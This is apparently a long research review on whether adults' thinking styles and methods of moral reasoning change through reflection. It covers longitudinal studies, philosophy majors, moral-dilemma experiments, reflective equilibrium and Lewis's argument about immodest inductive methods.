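The main evidence on adults is *A longitudinal study on the stability of the need for cognition* (Bruinsma and Crutzen, 2018), a Dutch study of 5,746 people aged 16 to 95. Participants filled in an 18-question scale five times between 2008 and 2014. The average score, on a range from 1 to 7, rose by 0.24 points among people under 25. It fell by 0.06 points among those aged 25 to 49 and by 0.10 among those aged 50 and over. These changes are in scale points, so they aren't directly comparable with the Luxembourg figures, but they are clearly small for most adults. Individual changes varied, most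 of all in the youngest group.

The study also reports correlations of 0.12 for the youngest group, 0.19 for the middle group and 0.11 for the oldest. Aerts and colleagues call these autoregressive correlations, which concern how well one score predicts the next, and this is probably the right interpretation. In a model that also fits each person's own trend over time, such a correlation typically covers only what the trend leaves unexplained, so it can be low even when people's rankings mostly stay the same. The best adult study therefore probably doesn't directly show how stable those rankings are. Matthes and colleagues instead list the correlations as stabilities over six and a half years, but that would mean adults' rankings change almost at random in that time, which would be astonishing given how other traits behave.

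All of these studies measured need for cognition. Fan, Zhang and Hong (2021), in *The malleability of thinking styles over one year*, instead asked 743 university students about a broader set of thinking styles, or preferred ways of using one's abilities. Over a year, the average scores changed by more than chance would easily explain. The students' rankings stayed strongly consistent, as did each student's profile of stronger and weaker preferences, and only a small share of individuals showed real change. Fan and colleagues conclude that thinking styles are stable states but not fixed characteristics.

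Following people through ordinary life doesn't reveal why they change, which a forecaster would like to know. The students in Fan's study might have changed because of their courses, their friends or their age.

### Does studying philosophy change how people think?

Philosophy students are among the closest real examples of people who reflect for a long time, since they spend years examining arguments. They do well on tests of reasoning, but Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* and found no evidence that philosophy was the cause. People who already think in a certain way may be more likely to choose philosophy. Students in the first week of an introductory course already scored far above the general population on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test.

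Separating the two explanations requires knowing how students thought before they started. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) uses surveys that American students filled in at the start of their first year of college and again at the end of their last. The data, collected between 1990 and 2019, cover 649,511 students at 804 institutions, including 4,843 philosophy majors.

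The surveys included two questionnaires about thinking style. Habits of Mind covers traits such as curiosity, intellectual rigor and, to some extent, humility. Pluralistic Orientation in effect measures open-mindedness. The measures of ability were students' self-reported scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, and later on the GRE and LSAT, the entrance tests for graduate school and law school.

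Philosophy did attract students who already scored higher on some of these measures. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. The corresponding figure was 34% for Habits of Mind and 13% for Pluralistic Orientation, while mathematics scores made no significant difference. The absolute differences are small because so few students major in philosophy. Fewer than 8 in every 1,000 students in the sample did, and 57% greater odds would raise that to about 12.

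Prinzing and Vazquez then compared students at the end of college, adjusting for where they had started. Roughly, they asked whether a philosophy major finishes ahead of another student with the same starting score. The results below give the gaps in standard deviations and philosophy's rank among majors with at least 200 students.

| Final measure | Starting measure | Philosophy majors' lead | Rank |
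|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | SAT | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | SAT | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | SAT | No significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | Same questionnaire | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | Same questionnaire | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The first three rows concern ability. Philosophy majors averaged 573 on the GRE Verbal, compared with 540 for everyone else, and 157 on the LSAT, compared with 155. The last two rows concern style, and their gaps are about half the size of the largest gap. If scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.24 means that the average philosophy major scores higher than about 59% of comparable students, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

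The ability scores come from students who graduated between 1994 and 2004, and the questionnaire scores from 2010 onwards, so nobody can use these data to check whether the students whose ability improved were the ones whose style changed.

The evidence on ability and style has different weaknesses. The SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so students who arrived with a talent for logic may have had a head start that adjusting for SAT scores didn't remove. The style comparison has a better baseline, since students answered the same questions twice, but it relies on students' descriptions of their own thinking. Philosophy teachers tell students to question their assumptions, and after four years of this, students might be more inclined to say they do, even if their thinking hasn't changed.

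Prinzing and Vazquez tested some other explanations. Perhaps only the best philosophy students take the GRE or LSAT, which would inflate the average. If so, SAT scores should be a stronger predictor of who takes these tests among philosophy majors than among other students, but the researchers found no sign of this. They also reran the comparison with students weighted so that the two groups were similar in SAT scores, sex, race, religion, family income, politics, parents' education and other characteristics. The leads in ability stayed about the same, and those on the two questionnaires rose to about 0.3. However, the weighting didn't use students' first-year questionnaire answers, so the lower figures of 0.24 and 0.21 are probably better estimates.

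Because first-year scores are noisy, adjusting for them could still leave in a little of the selection effect. Judging by the selection figures, philosophy majors started roughly 0.3 standard deviations ahead on Habits of Mind. If a fifth of the variation in first-year scores is noise and 70% of a real lead survives to the end of college, the adjustment would miss 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 0.04 standard deviations. On these made-up but reasonable figures, this noise would explain only a sixth of the 0.24.

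A more serious worry is that people may choose philosophy because they are already changing. Two first-year students might have identical scores, but one has just begun to doubt the religion she grew up in. That doubt might make her more likely both to take up philosophy and to become more open-minded whatever she studies. Their starting scores wouldn't show this difference. Only assigning majors at random would rule out this explanation, and few students would agree to that.

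It is also unclear whether the change lasts. Students filled in the second survey at the end of their degree, when many were still attending seminars where people expected them to ask questions and consider opposing views. A lasting change would still be present after they had worked in an office for a few years.

Still, an effect of around 0.2 standard deviations on style seems more likely than none. It is mainly relevant to the premise that change depends on what a person thinks about. Both groups spent about four years at college, so growing up doesn't explain the gap between them. A forecaster who added the same change to every student's starting score would underestimate the philosophers' scores. But the forecaster could correct this by adding a further 0.2 standard deviations for each student who will major in philosophy, without knowing which arguments she will meet or in what order.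 To show that a forecaster needs to know the order too, researchers would have to find that students on the same course end up with different styles because they met the material in different sequences. Prinzing and Vazquez did not test this.

### The case for stable styles

All of these findings are compatible with the view that thinking styles are basically stable. The large changes happened to children, whose personalities are still forming. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022), a meta-analysis with rank-order data on 178,503 people, found that personality traits become more stable through early life and plateau in young adulthood. If need for cognition behaves like other traits in adults, as it did among the Flemish adolescents, it should be about as stable by 25 as it will ever be. The small changes in the Dutch averages are consistent with this.

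Deliberate attempts to change people's thinking styles have not had much success either. Lavrijsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which children's need for cognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations after training in reasoning, but the gain had vanished three months later. Philosophy students report a change of similar size after several years of instruction, at an age when people change relatively easily. Judith, who has a job and a daughter and reads about fish in the evenings, would presumably change less.

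Selection also supports the view that thinking styles are stable. The students who chose philosophy were already more curious and open-minded than their peers, so their style partly determined what they went on to study. A person's starting score can therefore partly predict which experiences they will have, as well as how they will react to them. Experiences that people seek out because they suit their existing style will often reinforce it.

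There is a good argument for treating an adult's thinking style as fixed over a few years of ordinary life. *Personality over time* (2021), from Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, pools old studies of personality tests and estimates a correlation of 0.96 over one year, which is about how long Judith deliberated about fish. At that level, the typical error in a one-year forecast is only 0.28 standard deviations.

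Adults mostly keep the same friends, work and sources of news, so little pushes them to reason differently. The stability of their thinking styles under such weak pressure may not predict what would happen to someone who spent every day for ten years examining the foundations of her moral views, with the best critics available.

The measures are also very broad. Bleidorn and colleagues found that narrow measures of a trait's components were less stable than measures of the whole trait, and Judith's conclusion may depend on something very narrow. Over the year, she could stop treating her feelings about animals as evidence but still enjoy thinking as much as before, and so get the same need for cognition score.

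### From a few years to a thousand

Idealized deliberation might last far longer than any study, so a forecaster would have to extrapolate. Two simple models show how much the forecast depends on the method of extrapolation.

Suppose first that the correlation between people's original and later rankings in thinking style falls by the same proportion each year. Replication Index calculates that a one-year correlation of 0.96 would then imply one of about 0.65 after ten years, but warns that the rate may not be constant. Extending the calculation gives a correlation of little more than 0.1 after fifty years and practically zero after a thousand. On this model, measuring someone's style at the start of a very long deliberation would be pointless.

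Now suppose that part of a trait never changes. Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019) cites a model in which lasting traits account for about 70% of the reliable differences in personality between people. If the other 30% fades at a constant rate, the correlation after *t* years is

*r*(*t*) = 0.7 + 0.3 × *a*ᵗ

where *a* is the share of the changeable part that carries over each year. Setting *a* to 0.87 gives the same one-year correlation as before, 0.96. After ten years the correlation is 0.77, after fifty it is 0.70, and after a thousand years it is still 0.70.

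The two models' predictions match after one year, differ modestly after ten and are completely different after a thousand. Even the optimistic model leaves a typical error of 0.71 standard deviations. Its lasting part is also estimated from people who lived ordinary lives for a limited time. Something that looks permanent over a decade or two could still fade over centuries, and no study could have detected it.

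Averages are just as hard to extrapolate. The effect of studying philosophy must level off somewhere, because if four years shift Habits of Mind by 0.24 standard deviations and the effect kept accumulating at that rate, a thousand years would produce an absurd shift of 60. Nobody knows whether it levels off at 0.3 standard deviations or at 3. Prinzing and Vazquez suggest comparing philosophy majors with students who minored in it and so studied less of it. That would at least show whether the second half of a degree has as much effect as the first.

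Idealization would also remove some of the things that change people in ordinary life. If the older Dutch participants came to enjoy thinking slightly less because they were aging, a person who deliberates without aging wouldn't show the same decline. But idealization usually gives the person greater abilities, which may affect their thinking style. Among the Flemish adolescents, those with higher cognitive ability were more likely to be in the group with high need for cognition, although the evidence on whether ability makes it *grow* is mixed. If it does, making Judith cleverer could change her style before she considers any arguments about fish.

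## Does moral reflection change how people reach moral judgments?

Experiments on moral judgment are closer to Judith's situation than general questionnaires, because participants judge particular cases, sometimes more than once. But most experiments record only the judgments, and people can change a judgment without changing how they reach it.

### Verdicts, principles and methods

Suppose Judith used to see sport fishing as harmless fun and now thinks it is wrong. Her verdict has changed, and she may also have changed a principle, if she once held that only people matter morally and now includes any animal that can suffer. But her reasoning style has changed only if she reaches her verdicts by a new method. For example, she may have used to ask only how a case felt, and now also ask whether she would say the same about a dog.

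A researcher who asks Judith only about fishing can't tell these changes apart. It would help to ask about something she hasn't been thinking about, such as a friend who lies on a job application. Her new view of animals gives her no reason to judge the friend differently, but a new habit of comparing cases might lead her to, since she could ask whether she would excuse the same lie from a stranger.

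*Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* describes an experiment by Leman and Duveen, who told nine-year-olds about two boys. John opens a door and unknowingly knocks over a tray, smashing six cups, and David breaks one cup while trying to get at some sweets. Most of the children thought John was naughtier. When children who disagreed talked it over in pairs, they were five times more likely to settle on David. They may have begun to judge accidents in general by what people meant to do, or they may have changed their minds only about David. A second story about a different accident would have helped to tell which.

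Principles and methods can overlap. "Save the most lives," for example, is both a claim about what matters and a procedure for deciding. It is part of someone's reasoning style if they use it to reach moral judgments, but not if they merely agree with it when asked.

### A few minutes of reflection

Much of the debate goes back to two experiments that Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported in 2012. In the first, people rated how acceptable it would be to kill one person to save several. In one dilemma, a submarine captain could shoot a dying crewman so that the oxygen would last for everyone else. The researchers expected the trick questions in the Cognitive Reflection Test to make people more reflective, so they gave it to some participants before the dilemmas and to the others afterwards. Those who took the test first found the killings more acceptable, which suggested that reflection makes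 people weigh costs and benefits instead of following their initial horror.

In *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, Pereira (2024) repeated the experiment with less familiar puzzles and reported the results of earlier attempts by Attie and Knobe and by Fereday. Ratings run from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

| Study | People | Puzzles first | Puzzles afterwards |
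|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012 | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Attie and Knobe, 2017 | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday, 2019 | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira, 2024 | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 |

The three later studies give an average difference of about 0.02 points when weighted by size, compared with 0.52 in the original. Pereira also lists a successful replication from 2014 by Paxton and others, but its main comparison involved only 17 people. In *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, Gouiran and Cova (2024) cite that same paper as an example of how hard such effects are to replicate. They also suggest that these methods may fail to make people reflect at all. If so, the failed replications don't show that reflection has no effect.

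The second experiment comes closer to testing how people reach moral judgments. Participants read about a brother and sister who have sex, and then read a strong or weak argument that this was morally acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when people had extra time to think. If this result were reliable, time to think would make people more responsive to the quality of an argument. However, Czech researchers repeated the experiment with 347 students and then with 717, and extra time made no difference. The strength of the argument had no detectable effect in the first replication and a very small one in the second.

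The psychologist Jonathan Haidt had already interviewed people about a similar story. On average they gave nine reasons for condemning the couple, and most still condemned them after the interviewer had rebutted every reason. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* argues that this isn't necessarily irrational, since people may have good intuitions that they can't put into words. So whether people keep or give up a verdict under pressure is only weak evidence of how good their method is.

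Some researchers instead vary what an action would achieve and whether it breaks a moral norm, then measure which of these affects people's choices. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that when people thought about the reasons for their choices, they became more sensitive to norms but no more sensitive to consequences. This is closer to a change in how people reach verdicts, though it goes against the idea that reflection makes people more utilitarian. The participants were also asked to think about their reasons, and doing so may not become a habit.

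Comparisons between people have given steadier results. People who score as more reflective more often accept killing one person to save several. But as Gouiran and Cova point out, most of these studies asked only whether the killing was permissible. Utilitarians think it is required. In two earlier studies, people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to call the killing permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29), but not more likely to call it required (−0.03 and −0.13). In their own studies, of 455 and 428 people, Gouiran and Cova found that more reflective people were also more lenient about minor wrongs, and that this leniency helped explain why they more often accepted the killing. Someone who calls the killing permissible may therefore have counted the lives saved, or may just rarely condemn anyone.

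*Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* suggests that any differences between intuitive and reflective people may already be present in their first reactions, before anyone has overridden an intuition. If so, Judith's style could change because her intuitions change, and an experiment designed to detect her overriding her intuitions would miss the change.

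### Principles and the reasons people favor

Thinking about a single case can weaken people's belief in a moral principle. In 2015, Horne, Powell and Hummel gave participants a dilemma in which almost everyone rejects the action that would do the most good. Considering the dilemma lowered participants' belief in a utilitarian principle that they otherwise strongly endorsed, and the change lasted for several hours.

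But those people could have been using the same method throughout. Anyone who trusts firm verdicts about cases over general principles will drop a principle when the two conflict. Philosophers call the goal of such adjustments reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and verdicts fit together. Judith could revise most of her moral principles and verdicts on the way there without changing how she settles conflicts between them.

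The Defining Issues Test provides evidence over a longer period. It builds on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through stages. People read a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug for his dying wife, and rate and rank a list of considerations by importance. They score higher if they favor general principles over self-interest or convention. In a 2002 review of 172 studies of undergraduates, King and Mayhew found large gains associated with attending college, even after allowing for age and initial scores.

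This is some of the best evidence for change, because the test measures what people consider relevant, not just what they conclude. But as with philosophy majors, the students may have been changing already, or may have learned to recognize the kind of reason that professors respect without using it when they decide. Individual scores on such tests can also be quite noisy. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) lists correlations ranging from 0.44 to 0.72 between repeated sittings of other tests in Kohlberg's tradition.

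### Trained philosophers and the order of cases

If years of moral argument improved the way people reach verdicts, clearly irrelevant details should affect professional philosophers less than other people. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two dilemmas in which one death would save five people from a runaway boxcar. In one (Switch), someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone either pushes a person into its path (Push) or drops them there through a trapdoor (Drop).

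The order of the dilemmas affected people's answers. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same moral rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference between philosophers and non-philosophers in the size of this effect.

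Wording mattered even more. Participants also chose how to respond to a disaster, for example a disease expected to kill 800 people. They could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 79% did when the same options were described in terms of deaths. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

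Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first dilemma was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection changed some verdicts, lowering the share who rated the two boxcar dilemmas the same from 54% to 39%. But it didn't detectably reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion.

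The comparison between philosophers and non-philosophers is fairly strong evidence because the study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a fairly modest difference. The comparisons among philosophers are weaker because the groups were smaller. However, nobody tested these philosophers before their training, and 98 seconds is a short time to consider such a complex problem.

Some of the apparent bias may be reasonable. "200 people will be saved" could mean that *at least* 200 will be, which makes the safe option better than it first appears. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect on the second disaster problem. Instead, people's choices moved closer to an even split when they had just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording.

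### Do only the first reactions persist?

Defenders of philosophical training could accept all of this and say that the training changes how people use their intuitions without changing the intuitions themselves. Wording might affect a philosopher's intuitions as strongly as anyone's, but the philosopher might correct for it when writing a paper. The gains that philosophy majors report in their habits of mind would fit this view.

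The order effects also partly fit this account. On a scale where 7 is the worst, people rated Switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a harsher case. Ratings of Push hardly changed, at 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. If people judged each dilemma purely by how it felt, with no carry-over from the last one, the order would make no difference. One explanation is that people want to be consistent, so they try to treat similar cases alike and give up the weaker intuition when it comes second.

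If philosophers demand more consistency than other people, they should show *larger* order effects. The results for professors specializing in ethics weakly support this. Of these professors, 26% rated the two dilemmas the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among other philosophers, the share rose from 42% to 52%. But the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution because they made many such comparisons. Non-philosophers also show order effects, which may therefore come from anchoring on the first answer.

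The cases philosophers have just seen may also affect the explicit principles they endorse. After judging Drop, 32% of philosophers said that harming someone face to face in order to help others is morally better than doing so impersonally, compared with 22% after judging Push. Non-philosophers showed no detectable shift. In their earlier 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that the order of cases affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, on which killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. They did not replicate this in the later study (59% accepted the doctrine with one order and 62% with the other), so the evidence about principles is mixed.

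To test the reply better, researchers could show philosophers both versions of a problem, point out any inconsistency, and give them a week to decide what to do about it. If the philosophers corrected themselves more sensibly than other people, training would have changed their method even though their first reactions were the same as everyone else's. A forecaster could then treat some of Judith's intuitions as fixed inputs, but would still have to predict how she handles conflicts between them.

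### How much judgments move anyway

People change their moral answers even when nobody has tried to change them, and any study of reflection has to allow for this. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, and asked again about a week later. On average, 49% of people changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14% switched sides of the scale. More than half the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma. So if 20% of students reversed their view on a dilemma after an ethics course, most of those reversals might have happened without it.

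Few of the changes seem to have come from reflection. In a third round with 241 of the same people, those who said they had changed their minds through thought or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. People who had changed an answer between the first two rounds were also more likely to change it again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as evidence that the changes weren't reasoned, because they would expect reasoned changes to last. However, the analysis counted any further change, not just a return to the original answer, so it would also count someone slowly working towards a new view.

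Of existing studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracking people's methods of moral judgment over time, though its aim is to inform the training of AI on people's moral preferences. It analyzes 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 decisions about which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as years of life gained, number of dependent children and past drinking.

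For each person and session, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the choices from these features. Comparing two such models on thousands of new pairs of patients can show a change in how someone weighs the features, even if they never see the same pair twice. Six pairs also appeared repeatedly, and people changed their answers to these 6% to 20% of the time on average.

The models from different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). This trend is better evidence of change than the disagreement itself. Careless answers alone would make models learned from only 60 choices differ between sessions, but they wouldn't make the models differ more over time unless people were also getting more careless.

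Participants changed in different ways. About half, those who answered the repeated pairs most steadily, came to rely on fewer features. Another 153 people, whose answers and models were both unsteady, kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave them, which might be real rethinking or just inconsistency. Keswani and colleagues note that relying on fewer features could mean people had worked out what they cared about or that they were getting tired, and choices alone don't show which. For the least steady group, models trained on one session usually got worse at predicting choices over time.

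### A study that would isolate style

None of these studies both has people reflect for a long time and measures how they reach moral judgments. A study that did both could randomly assign people to three groups. Two groups would meet weekly for three months to read and argue about the ethics of eating fish. The third would spend the same amount of time arguing about a nonmoral question, such as how to forecast elections. All three would learn the same facts about fish, so better information alone couldn't explain a difference between them.

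Participants would take the same kind of test twice before the sessions start, a week apart, to measure how much their answers change without the sessions. They would take it again when the sessions end, six months later and two years later. Each test would need new cases, since people might remember their earlier answers, and many of the cases should be about topics nobody has discussed in the sessions, such as promises or inheritance. Each case would include the facts, so participants wouldn't have to fill them in from their own beliefs.

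The test would have to measure several aspects of method. One part could vary the features of cases, as Keswani and colleagues did, to estimate which features each person gives weight to. Another could attach strong or weak arguments to cases, to see whether people respond to the difference. To measure the effect of wording, the same person would have to judge both versions of a case, some days apart. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups can't accurately estimate the size of these effects. For example, the shift from 32% to 79% among philosophers means at least 47% of them would answer differently under the other wording, but the figure could be as high as 89% if the wording pushed some people the opposite way.

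People would also state their principles, so that the researchers could compare the three kinds of change. If the fish groups differed from the control group only in their answers about fish, their verdicts would have changed. If they also endorsed different principles about animals, but judged promises and inheritance just as the control group did, their principles would probably have changed but not their style of reasoning. If they handled the undiscussed topics differently, for example by responding more to good arguments and less to wording, and still did so two years later, that would be evidence of a change in style.

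The study would have to be large. Suppose the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect that studying philosophy seems to have on thinking style. Without adjusting for starting scores, the study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for them would reduce this to about 220 if starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.66, which is what Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for moral ratings made a week apart. The correlation over two years would probably be lower, and many people would drop out. Of the 394 people who passed Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's first attention check, only 241 were left in the analysis two weeks later.

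The two fish groups would get the same arguments in opposite orders. If this led to lasting differences in how they judge cases about promises, that would be evidence that styles of moral reasoning are path dependent. The surveys of philosophy majors didn't test this.

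## Can a way of reasoning give good grounds for replacing itself?

If a study like this found lasting changes in reasoning style, we still wouldn't know whether people had good reasons for them. Judith might come to distrust her gut feelings because she found something wrong with them, or because she spends her evenings with people who distrust theirs. The difference matters to a forecaster because some reasons would persuade anyone. If Judith adds a column of figures wrongly and then rechecks it, a forecaster can predict her new answer from arithmetic alone. If her changes in style follow from reasons like that, a forecaster could work them out without modeling her.

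A change that people have a reason to make isn't always predictable, since some reasons persuade only people with certain priorities, and a change that merely happens to people can be easy to predict if it happens to everyone. A more basic difficulty is that Judith has to use her present way of reasoning to judge that it is worse than another, because it is the only one she has.

### Adjusting rules and judgments to each other

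In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed an account of how people can correct their own rules of inference. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Goodman thought a rule is acceptable if it fits the particular inferences people accept, and an inference is acceptable if it fits the rules they refuse to give up. When a rule and an inference conflict, people can give up either one.

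Suppose Judith's brother plays roulette. After five reds in a row he bets on black, because he feels that black is due. But he also believes that earlier spins don't affect the next one, and he would laugh at anyone who expected a coin to land heads today because it landed tails yesterday. He could make his beliefs consistent by deciding that earlier results do affect later ones, but he would have to give up far more than one bet. So he gives up the bet. He didn't need a new method, because he could use some of his judgments to correct another.

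His mistake is a common one called the gambler's fallacy, and critics have used it against Goodman. Someone who made the same mistake about coins, dice and the weather would have rules and inferences that agree perfectly. Defenders reply that these must also fit other things, including the standards of good inference that logicians have worked out, so the consistent gambler would have to reconcile his rule with probability theory. Harman and Kulkarni worry instead that the process is fragile, because some features of a person's beliefs can trigger large changes in where it ends. If they are right, a small mistake in describing Judith at the start could ruin a forecast.

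John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. According to the current version of the encyclopedia's entry, he started from considered judgments, which people make when they are informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match these judgments and changes only a few of the judgments. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against each. Ideally they would consider every such principle and argument, although Rawls doubted that anyone could. Daniels, in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, rejects the common view that a moral theory consists only of judgments and principles. He adds background theories, for example about what a person is or what morality is for.

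In wide reflective equilibrium, we can revise the method itself. Rawls proposed finding principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. If the resulting principles clashed with our considered judgments, we were to change the conditions of the agreement and try again.

People can also revise the rule for which judgments count. Peter Singer argues that we recoil from pushing someone to their death, but not from killing someone by diverting a boxcar, because our ancestors could kill at close range and had no railways. He thinks it doesn't matter morally how long a way of killing has been possible, and concludes that reflective equilibrium gives such judgments too large a role. Defenders of the method can accept his point and either stop counting judgments with this kind of origin as considered, or let them in and discount them later.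 Either change alters which feelings they treat as evidence, and so alters their style of reasoning.

### One step of revision

Most steps towards equilibrium are less dramatic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people first think that rationing medical treatment by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages, while people don't change race. If a health service favors the young throughout everyone's life, each person gets the advantage early and the disadvantage later. They may conclude that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable. They have changed a verdict and refined a principle, but they still reason by comparing cases.

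A similar step can change the method. Suppose Judith starts with the rule that her strong feelings about a case are evidence if she is calm and informed. The thought of someone drowning a kitten horrifies her, but the thought of a fish suffocating on a deck doesn't bother her. By her rule, her different reactions are evidence of a moral difference between the two cases.

She then goes through a dozen other animals and finds that her horror depends on whether the animal cries out. But she is sure that hurting a child who can't make a sound is as bad as hurting any other child. She also wouldn't trust a juror whose verdicts depended on how loudly the victim wept. So she amends her rule: a strong, calm feeling is evidence *unless* it depends on something she considers morally irrelevant.

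This step isn't circular, because nothing Judith used to reach it relies on the amended rule. She used an observation about her reactions, her conviction about the child and a standard she already applied to jurors. Her conviction about the child is a strong, calm feeling, so under the old rule she should take it seriously. She found a reason to change the old rule by applying it to more cases.

However, she can conclude from the amended rule only that the gap between her reactions isn't evidence. She could close the gap by caring more about fish or less about kittens, and other people might accept everything she has said so far and choose differently.

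### Lewis's requirement

Judith kept most of her way of reasoning while she changed one rule. An argument from David Lewis suggests that she couldn't have replaced all of it for good reasons.

Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, imagines someone choosing an inductive method, a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly they believe things. They want the most accurate method, but they can't tell which that is without already knowing the answers. They have to estimate each method's accuracy, and they need an inductive method to do that. Lewis compares this to choosing a consumer magazine when the magazines also rank each other, so you would have to know which magazine to read before you could use the rankings to choose one.

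In Lewis's terms, method *C* recommends method *C*′ if, for every rival *C*″,

E_C[accuracy of *C*′ | *e*] ≥ E_C[accuracy of *C*″ | *e*]

where *e* is the evidence and E_C is the estimate that someone using *C* would make. A method is *immodest* if it recommends itself. This is easy to achieve. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable, and sees the answer "Yes." So immodesty doesn't make a method trustworthy. But Lewis thinks a trustworthy method must have it, because otherwise anyone who trusted the method would have to take its advice and leave. He calls immodesty a necessary condition for stable trust.

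Lewis applied this test to a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which differ in only one respect that we could reasonably call a style. Suppose Judith reads about 10 species of fish and learns that 8 of them guard an injury. How likely is it that the next species does too? In Carnap's methods, she adds *λ* imaginary species to her sample, half of which guard an injury and half of which don't:

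probability = (8 + *λ*/2) / (10 + *λ*)

With *λ* = 0 she goes entirely by what she has seen and answers 80%. With *λ* = 10 she answers 65%, and with *λ* = 90 she answers 53%. The higher *λ* is, the more cautiously she learns from experience.

Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error in estimating how common things are from samples of a given size. He proved that on any sample, exactly one value of *λ* is immodest. That value depends only on the population size, the sample size, and how evenly the sample divides among the kinds. This would let a forecaster calculate from the evidence alone how cautious a reasonable person should be.

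But if everything in the sample is of one kind, or there is no sample, the immodest value is 0. After reading about a single species that guards its injuries, Judith would have to be certain that the next one does too. Lewis considers this clearly unreasonable. He keeps the requirement of immodesty and suggests changing the measure of accuracy, considering a wider range of methods, or both.

Suppose we instead score only the answers that people give on the evidence they actually have. Judith uses *λ* = 10 and thinks there is a 65% chance that the next species guards its injuries. Her brother uses *λ* = 0 and thinks there is an 80% chance. Each can calculate the squared error they should expect from either answer:

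| | Expected error of answering 65% | Expected error of answering 80% |
|---|---|---|
| By Judith's estimate | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| By her brother's estimate | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Each expects their own answer to do better, because the answer with the lowest expected squared error is always the probability a person already holds. On this measure, every value of *λ* is immodest on any evidence. The requirement no longer leads to absurd certainty, but it no longer selects a style either. Two people with the same evidence can each consider the other's level of caution and find no reason to adopt it.

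So it seems that a person can't have a good reason to replace their method. If Judith's method is immodest, she has no reason to leave it, and if it isn't, she shouldn't have trusted it. She can still expect a marine biologist to be more accurate than she is, because the biologist has more evidence, but she is still using her own method when she defers to the biologist.

### What a person can replace

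One reply is that people get new evidence about their own reliability. For example, when Judith's answers flipped because the wording changed, she had a good reason to rely less on her moral intuitions. Lewis can accept this, because his definition refers to the evidence a person has. A method that is immodest now may stop being immodest when the person gets new evidence.

A simpler explanation of why Judith's change was possible is that she judged her intuitions by Bayes' rule and some assumptions about how often unreliable intuitions flip, and she kept using these throughout. This broader method governed her local method of trusting her gut. Most changes that psychologists study are probably like this. For example, the players who learned to plan backwards in the spider game were trying to win money both before and after the change.

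Elga (2007) argues in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, later a chapter in *Disagreement* (Feldman and Warfield, 2010), that a fundamental method can never coherently recommend a competitor. He calls a method fundamental if no other method governs or evaluates its use. Suppose method M requires anyone who sees lightning and then a rainbow to believe X, while method N requires them to believe Y, and nobody can hold both beliefs. Suppose M also requires anyone who sees lightning to switch to N. Nobody who sees lightning and then a rainbow can then follow M, because it directly requires them to believe X and, by requiring them to switch to N, also requires them to believe Y.

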